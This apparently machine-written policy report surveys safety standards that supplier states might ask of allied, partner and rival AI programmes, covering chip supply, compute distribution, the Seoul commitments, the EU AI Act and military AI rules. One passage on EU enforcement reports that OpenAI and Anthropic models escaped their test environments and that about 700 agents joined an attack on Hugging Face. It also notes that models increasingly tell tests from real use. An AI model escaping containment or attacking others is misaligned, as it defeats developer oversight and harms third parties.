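# Safety standards for AI programmes in allied and strategically important states

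## Background: whose AI programmes, and what a safety standard can ask of them

A state's AI programme consists of the companies, laboratories, data centres and public agencies through which it builds or uses AI systems. Few states can run such a programme alone. Most buy chips from abroad, rent computing capacity from foreign cloud companies or use models that foreign companies trained, which gives the governments of the supplier countries some influence over how these states behave. The policy question is which safety practices those governments can reasonably use this influence to seek from an ally, a friendly state with which they have no defence treaty, or a rival that has little reason to cooperate.

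A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing text and computer code. Developers train frontier models on very large amounts of data. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are the numbers that record the strength of the connections in its network. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. A supplier state controls an AI input that others need, such as advanced chips or frontier models, and a recipient state obtains such an input from abroad, though many states are both.

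### Why one state's AI programme concerns another

An AI system can cause harm outside the country that built or hosted it. Accidents can cross borders, as shown by the breach of an Australian government portal, which is relevant to the later argument about conditions. A thief who copied a model's weights from a badly guarded data centre in one country could also run the model in another, without its developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, notes that nobody can recall weights that developers publish on purpose, and that users can remove the safeguards on them more easily. The same would hold for a stolen copy. Third parties may also misuse a lawfully supplied model. According to the same report, criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

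Competition between governments adds a different concern, because a government that believes a rival is about to overtake it sees caution as a disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to American and Chinese lawmakers who appeared to retreat from their more ambitious proposals for regulating large-scale AI, each side wary of falling behind the other.

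The evidence for these concerns is uneven. Misuse has been documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on work published before December 2025, judged that existing systems could not yet escape everyone's control, but it also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. The argument from competition depends on a reading of politicians' motives, and it can support quite different policies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that democracies should stay clearly ahead, because a tighter race puts more pressure on them to cut corners. Baker and colleagues see much the same pressure but favour agreements that each side can check. They reason that a state that holds back alone may fall behind while doing little to reduce the danger, since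 a rival's carelessly developed system could still cause damage worldwide. A supplier gains safety largely by choosing whom it supplies if *The Compute Coalition* is right, but it also needs rules that bind the states it refuses to supply if Baker and colleagues are right.

### The points of control

A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits; TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips; and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute. There are few alternatives to TSMC. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung held 5.9% of the world market for contract chip manufacturing and China's SMIC held 5.4%, according to figures from the market research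 firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan. Those shares cover all types of chip, not only AI chips.

To break out of this arrangement, a state would need not only a chip factory but also high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% by value of these two scarce components in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies. These figures suggest that memory and packaging limited the supply of AI chips more than processor manufacturing did.

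The chips then go mostly to a few countries and companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at around 75%, China's at 14% and the European Union's at under 5%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings, gives similar proportions by another method, using customs and production records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

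Model development is concentrated where the chips are. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier" because it includes historically significant and heavily cited models, so even fewer states have a frontier developer. Cost partly explains this concentration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government would also have to find the chips, electricity and engineers.

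American companies still depend on a Taiwanese manufacturer and on Dutch machines, so if the United States uses its position as a supplier to put pressure on its partners, some of them can put pressure on it in return.

### Allies, partners and a rival

The treaty allies of the United States include the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and, through NATO, most members of the European Union. Several are weak as hosts, developers or both. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI chip cluster in operation when Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026. All of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to hold less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. The Carnegie study identifies delay as the main cause. In its financial model, a one-year wait costs a 100-megawatt American data centre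 more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled.

A rule about testing frontier models before release would have little effect in allies such as Italy or Australia, because hardly anyone there trains one. Their main stake is as users of models that American companies built. They suffer if those models fail, so they have good reason to ask what tests the supplier carried out. South Korea is more unusual because it has few chips at home but the third-highest national count of notable models.

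Some partners without a defence treaty have the opposite profile. The United Arab Emirates plans a campus near Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of data centres, which its AI minister said would cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). By October 2026, only the 1-gigawatt first phase, Stargate UAE, had moved beyond planning, with its first 200 megawatts due that year (The National, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Iranian strikes had damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March, and by September the Emirati planners were reworking the campus into a network of smaller, better protected sites. Even 200 megawatts is roughly what OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, was running at the end of 2025. The UAE also develops models, including Jais and K2 Think, and offers them to countries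 that cannot build their own, so it is a small supplier as well as a large recipient.

A state's alliances are a poor guide to its AI capacity. Saudi Arabia and India have also announced gigawatt-scale projects, though Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which lists them, warns that such projects may be more likely to fall through than American or European ones. Singapore relies more on foreign cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all operate there, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

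| State | Relation to the United States | Models of its own | Compute on its soil | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Treaty ally | 1 notable model in 2025 | New data centres wait 5–7 years for a grid connection | Stanford HAI; Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Japan | Treaty ally | None in the 2025 country chart | Domestic and foreign cloud companies; grid waits of over 5 years around Tokyo | Stanford HAI; *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*; Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
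| South Korea | Treaty ally | 5 notable models in 2025 | No major known cluster in operation; 3 GW and 1 GW projects announced | Stanford HAI; Phillips-Robins and colleagues; Europe 2031 |
| EU members | Mostly treaty allies | France: 1 notable model in 2025 | Under 5% of the world total, all members together | Stanford HAI; Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| UAE | Partner | Jais, K2 Think | Up to 5 GW planned; first 200 MW due in 2026 | Cabral; The National |
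| Saudi Arabia | Partner | None in the 2025 country chart | Projects of 1.5 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW announced | Stanford HAI; Europe 2031 |
| India | Partner | None in the 2025 country chart | Four American cloud companies; projects of 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW announced | Stanford HAI; *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*; Europe 2031 |
| Singapore | Partner | None in the 2025 country chart | Three American cloud companies | Stanford HAI; *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* |
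| China | Rival | 30 notable models in 2025 | 14% of the world total | Stanford HAI; Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

A data centre's location is a poor guide to who controls it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) used public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and tried to identify the nationality of each operator, the company that runs the facility or sells cloud services from it. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of value was 56%. These are first estimates. Data collection ended in 2024, investment is used as a proxy for computing power, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value.

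The finding matters because international law recognises more than one basis for jurisdiction. A host government has authority over what happens on its territory, while the operator's home government can claim jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they work. The US government may therefore be able to influence a data centre in Riyadh or Mumbai long after the chips are exported, provided that an American company runs it. The host can still tax, inspect and regulate the facility. But a model running there will fall behind without updates from its provider, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a foreign provider might cut access in a crisis.

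A supplier country has more ways to enforce a requirement in facilities that its own companies operate, and the two Gulf programmes differ in who the operators would be. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a preliminary agreement under which the UAE might receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Of these, 400,000 would go to American companies working inside the country and 100,000 to G42, the Emirati company behind the campus. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company HUMAIN expects to own and run its Nvidia-based data centres itself, starting with 18,000 chips.

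China is a rival that depends only partly on American technology. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Yet Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute inside China by rated performance, which Epoch AI cautions may differ from performance in use. China also obtains chips through smuggling, and suppliers cannot attach conditions to chips they do not know they are supplying. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total compute.

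China is also a supplier. In eight countries, Richardson and colleagues could link investment only to Chinese operators. Chinese companies work in Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, among other places. They account for 5% of total value, compared with 48% for American companies, though the Chinese figure is probably too low because China discloses so little. Even so, they give some recipients another seller if they dislike American terms.

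### Safety, security and use limits

Officials use the word "standard" for requirements with quite different purposes. A safety standard is meant to stop an AI system from causing harm through its own behaviour or foreseeable misuse. For instance, a developer might have to test how much a new model would help someone acquire a weapon of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before wide release. A security standard is meant to stop theft, smuggling or diversion of chips, weights or computing capacity, typically through locks, customer checks and inventories. A use limit restricts what a recipient may do with the technology, for example by banning mass surveillance.

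A data centre can meet a security standard and still fail a safety standard. Its operator might guard it perfectly, report the location of every chip, admit inspectors whenever they ask and never have lost a file, while a company inside trains a powerful model that nobody has tested and plans to release it the day training ends. An inspector checking for missing chips would find nothing wrong, but would not learn whether the model will help a novice make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. Baker and colleagues draw a similar line in their scheme for checking compliance, which treats accounting for the use of known data centres and establishing that a model has the required properties as separate tasks.

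The failures can also occur separately in other ways. A company might test its model carefully but leave the weights on a server that any competent thief could break into. Or it might test the model, guard it well and give it to an interior ministry that uses it to track dissidents, a harm that only a use limit could prevent.

Security contributes to safety because a stolen model can lose its safeguards, after which the developer's testing counts for little. This is a good reason to ask for both security and testing, since guarding an untested model protects the owner's property but does not change how the model behaves. Passing a test does not guarantee safety either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict the risks in real use. Security rules also have limits. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally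 allow Chinese customers to rent compute in data centres outside China, subject to restrictions on use and screening against sanctions lists. Even a perfect inventory of chips would therefore not reveal who was using them.

The difference matters in practice because the licence terms that Chavez expected for Gulf chip exports were all security terms: a ban on Chinese technology and personnel, activity logs, and American rights of inspection. Later chip export rules will need to be compared with these terms.

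Conditional access is supply that depends on requirements the recipient can meet, and that the supplier can withdraw if the recipient does not meet them. An outright ban does not qualify, since nothing the recipient does will lift it, and neither does publishing a model's weights, since nobody can take them back. Access through a developer's own servers fits the definition best. It was also the most common form of release among the notable models of 2025, used for 45 of the 95 in Stanford HAI's data. A waiver is a decision not to apply a standard to a state because the supplier needs that state's cooperation for something else. There is a clear motive for waivers in the Gulf, where governments can offer American companies electricity, capital and quick construction while new data centres in northern Virginia may wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

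## International AI safety norms and the states they reach

A supplier state that wants a partner to improve its safety practices can start with the commitments the partner has already made. Since 2023, governments and companies have adopted several international instruments on AI safety, which differ in who makes the commitments and what happens if they break them.

A company pledge is a developer's promise about its own conduct. It does not bind any government, and a company that breaks it risks little more than its reputation unless a legislature has written the promise into law. A political commitment, such as a summit declaration, is a government's statement of what it intends to do, and no court can enforce it. A treaty duty is an obligation under international law that a state takes on by ratifying (formally accepting) an agreement that has entered into force. The European Union's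 AI Act is ordinary legislation, but it may affect foreign developers more than the other three instruments because it applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU.

### The Seoul commitments

The widest company pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first. The UK government stressed their geographic spread, which included Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) from the UAE alongside the large American developers. G42, the Emirati company behind the planned Abu Dhabi campus, and South Korea's Naver and Samsung also signed. Four more companies joined later.

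*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, records each company's promise to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, during training. Each company also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to protect unreleased weights, so the pledge combines a safety standard with a security standard. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish frameworks describing how they would meet these commitments.

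The commitments do not create an inspector, but they give a role to a company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should seek that government's input on thresholds and share details too sensitive to publish with it or other trusted bodies, although "as appropriate" qualifies much of this. G42 would therefore explain itself to the UAE government, Naver to South Korea's and Zhipu to China's. The commitments give the United States no right to question G42, even if G42 trains its models on American chips.

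Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, TII from the UAE, Mistral AI from France and Inflection AI from the United States. IBM summarised its existing governance practices instead of publishing a framework, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that all three Chinese signatories had failed to publish a framework, but warns against treating this as a specifically Chinese problem.

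The existing frameworks commit companies to less than their titles suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18% and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, so low scores were likely in such a young field. The wording of the frameworks is a more practical problem for outside governments. Most of the companies say that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to establish later whether they kept their word. Companies can also break clear promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on evaluation results that its framework had led readers to expect.

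California and the EU have made parts of the pledge enforceable by law. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues caution that the legal meaning of a violation remains unclear. The EU uses similar frameworks as evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Where no such law applies, each company still decides for itself whether it has kept the pledge.

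### What governments have agreed

Governments have also made promises, most of them vaguer. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that they should work together to identify the risks. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but none committed to testing models or making its companies do so. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, records that China did not join the Seoul Declaration, the governments' counterpart to the company pledge, but later signed the Paris summit's declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration.

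The G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing before release and reporting incidents. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has run a system for companies to report how they apply the code. The OECD publishes their answers without auditing them. The code therefore gives a supplier state a common set of questions to ask a foreign developer, but no independent way to check the answers.

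A network of government AI institutes, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, works on that technical problem. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

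The network develops methods but does not enforce them, and it does not license or inspect developers. In July 2026 the network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, issued a guide to good practice for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The British institute tests foreign models separately from the network. Members also bring national aims to the work. NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes the American institute, CAISI, said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Common methods could still matter a good deal for conditional access, since a recipient is more likely to accept a test that its own institute helped to design. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India do not have this benefit because they are not members.

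The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the only treaty in this group. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence will enter into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 but is not a member of the Council, so three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. Until the treaty enters into force, its provisions bind nobody. States that have only signed it, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, should not act to defeat its purpose, but they need not carry it out.

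The convention would be an incomplete safety standard even once it was in force. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is closer to a limit on how AI is used than to a requirement to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. It also leaves out national defence. Each party may decide how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures and the EU will rely on the AI Act. Two parties could therefore comply fully and still require quite different things of the same developer.

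### The UAE's promises and those of its companies

In the UAE, the company G42 has gone further than the government on AI safety. In February 2025 it presented a safety framework in Paris, which it wrote with METR and SaferAI, a French AI risk management organisation. G42 monitors its models for two dangerous capabilities, assistance with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. The framework sets out four levels of deployment safeguards and four levels of protection for model weights, and G42 is to move to higher levels as the danger grows. The framework mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions.

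When it announced the framework, G42 also promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report. The first such report, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), was published that October. It describes a review committee that can halt a project in extreme cases and, above it, an executive council that gets its authority from the chief executive. These controls may be useful, but they are internal to the company, and a foreign supplier could not appeal to them.

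G42's written safety framework rates better than those of many Western companies. Stelling and colleagues ranked it third of twelve, with a score of 24%, and second for risk governance. The ranking deserves some caution because SaferAI researchers did the scoring after SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, a connection they disclose. It also assesses only what G42 promises, not what it does. Naver, which is based in a treaty ally, scored 10%. METR's comparison is consistent with these scores, since G42's framework contains capability thresholds and measures to secure model weights, and Naver's contains neither.

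TII made the same pledge as G42 but published no framework. The omission is more awkward because TII is a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government, though its signature did not commit the Emirati state. The UAE has signed the Bletchley Declaration, a political commitment, but has not signed the Council of Europe convention and does not belong to the network of institutes. None of these instruments obliges the UAE to make G42 keep its promises or TII publish a framework, so a supplier that wanted such an obligation would have to negotiate it.

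### The EU AI Act as a condition of entry

The EU has few frontier developers and little AI compute of its own, but it sets safety requirements for the companies of an ally it depends on, because those companies want European customers. It places conditions on access to its market, much as supplier states do on access to their technology.

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must prepare technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act places additional duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose failure or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these developers must evaluate their models, test them adversarially for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report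 serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Mistral never published the framework it had promised at Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it last on safety. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also gave failing grades to the American company xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Strict legislation at home had evidently not made Mistral a leader in safety, although the grades date from July 2026, before the EU could enforce the duties.

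Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

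The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information, the first of them on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but this looks like an error, since Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on them on 26 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set concerned copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies. A request does not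 imply that a company has broken the law, but the company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer.

The Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, after models from both companies had escaped their test environments. In the best-known case, some 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own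 agents were doing. The Commission was still analysing the replies to its first requests, and Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step.

These events show both the value and the limits of market access. An American company has to answer a European regulator even if it trained its model elsewhere. AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told members of the European Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But the incidents happened during testing, and withdrawing a model from European customers would not stop its developer from testing the next one in the United States. A recall would also deprive European businesses of a model for which they might have no domestic substitute. Staffing is another constraint, since only 40 of the AI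 Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The US government objects to European technology regulation more generally. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that the United States would not accept foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. That August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its own territory. These exchanges took place before the AI Office could impose fines, and they concerned digital rules in general, not safety testing in particular. The EU's case has probably become easier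 to make since the escapes. Virkkunen could point out in November that several American states were investigating too.

### China's proposals

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed that China set up an international body of its own, warning of an AI "monopoly". China's offer to developing countries included training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its published aims are general, such as promoting cooperation and guiding AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), which gives these aims, mentions no duty to test models and no inspections. The conference that followed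 also adopted action plans on development and on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

The ministry names Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Ten African and twelve Asian states joined in all, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These accounts do not name most of the Asian founders, so it is unclear from them whether the UAE or Saudi Arabia is a member. Indonesia and Brazil matter because they are large states that have good relations with Washington and may not want to choose between two sets of rules.

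China's domestic requirements partly overlap with Western ones. Since August 2023 companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI services to the public, if those services could influence opinion. Official guidance from 2025 also lists loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction among the risks of AI, much as Western frameworks do. The clearest difference is that Chinese rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", which makes the assessment partly an instrument of censorship. Chinese developers also disclose less about severe risks. Three signatories of the Seoul commitments published no framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. An American or European government could plausibly accept a Chinese test for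 weapons-related capabilities, but it could hardly treat the whole Chinese approval process as equivalent to its own.

### Which states stand outside

The table shows each state's position alongside that of its companies. Its sources are METR for the Seoul pledge, the Dutch government's treaty database for the convention, and the UK AI Security Institute for the network.

| State | Signatories of the Seoul pledge | Council of Europe convention | Network of institutes |
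|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 companies, 9 with frameworks | Signed | Member |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, through its American parent | Signed | Member |
| Japan | None | Signed | Member |
| South Korea | Naver (framework); Samsung (on-device framework only) | Not signed | Member |
| Australia | None | Not signed | Member |
| EU | Mistral (no framework) | Ratified | Member; France also has its own seat |
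| Singapore | None | Not signed | Member |
| UAE | G42 (framework); TII (no framework) | Not signed | Not a member |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Not signed | Not a member |
| India | None | Not signed | Not a member |
| China | Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI (no frameworks) | Not signed | Not a member |

India and Saudi Arabia are not part of any of the three, despite their plans for large data centres. South Korea, the ally with the most notable models, has not signed the convention. Membership of the network is the most common link among American allies, but it does not require them to regulate anyone.

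*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an essay by United Nations University rector Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers may move to countries with weaker rules if safety audits become too burdensome. Marwala names no developer that has done so, and access to chips and electricity probably matters more to the choice of site at present. He proposes an approach similar to Europe's, in which countries would recognise each other's core safety standards and require auditable records of training and testing as a condition of entering their markets. Such a rule would apply to a Saudi or Indian company selling its model abroad, but would have little effect on a model that a government built for domestic use.

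## Military AI: shared principles and the exclusion of defence

The main civilian rules on AI exclude armed forces, even though armies buy and build some of the systems most likely to kill people when they fail. Other rules apply to military AI, but most are statements of principle, and none gives one state the right to inspect another's systems.

### What the civilian rules leave out

The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as ministries. *Recital 24*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law has a role in governing defence. Under the same recital, an army's use of a system built for civilians also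 falls outside the Act.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells a general-purpose model to European businesses keeps its ordinary duties even if a defence ministry is also a customer, but a developer that builds a model only for an army has none of these duties. The boundary is less clear for police and intelligence work. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws may narrow the exception and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice.

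The European Commission (2025) traces the defence exclusion in the Council of Europe convention to the Council's Statute. Under a separate national security exemption, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a "blanket exemption". Parties must report to one another within two years of joining, but only on how they apply the convention to the public bodies and companies within its scope.

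For a state whose leading AI programme is military, these exclusions matter more than the rules. It could ratify the convention and sell compliant chatbots in Europe without ever testing the model that its army uses to choose targets. If a supplier state asked only for compliance with civilian rules, the assurances it received would be truthful but would cover only the less dangerous part of the programme. Civilian tests of a shared underlying model would help a little, but an army may retrain the model on its own data and connect it to sensors and weapons that those tests did not cover. The EU would also find it hard to object, since its members keep their own military programmes outside the Act.

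### What does apply to armed forces

The law of armed conflict applies to a weapon whether or not it contains AI. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. AI makes these reviews harder because an update can change a system after the lawyers have approved it. Some governments may decide that software that only proposes targets is not a weapon and needs no review.

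NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability is the most concrete because it includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO later set up a board to develop a certification standard, but each ally remains responsible for its own forces.

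The United States proposed a broader text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that 45 countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, had joined by that November. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the number at 54 by the first full meeting in March 2024. The declaration (AGORA, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023) calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, oversight by senior officials and the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each state decides what is appropriate.

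A third set of principles comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023. The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the most practical outcome document of the series (REAIM, 2026), though all its measures are voluntary. The document invites states to make testing part of military procurement, link each system to the uses for which they have tested it, keep audit trails and report incidents. States might also exchange visits to facilities, "where feasible and consistent with national security".

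The table compares the four. The figures for the declaration come from Akin Gump, and those for REAIM from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Instrument | Accepted by | Notable absences | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 weapons review | More than 170 parties to the protocol | United States, Israel, India, Türkiye | None |
| NATO principles, 2021 | All NATO members | Partners outside NATO | None |
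| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | China | None |
| REAIM outcome document, 2026 | 45 states | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel | None |

Support for REAIM has fallen. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed each of the first two outcome documents. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the joint declaration on the day. Delegates quoted in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* (The Straits Times) blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, and an adviser to the summit said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Ten more states have signed since, so the decline is smaller than it first appeared.

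The Spanish list also shows a division within NATO. Eight of the alliance's 32 members are not on it, including the United States, Poland and the three Baltic states. The list does not include their reasons. The Dutch defence minister, whose country signed, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. That fear would be understandable in countries that border Russia.

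The American position has changed at the United Nations as well. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). A year earlier the United States had supported a similar resolution and Israel had abstained. Both countries also opposed a separate resolution whose main practical step was three days of informal talks on military AI. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift on autonomous weapons partly to the change of administration in Washington.

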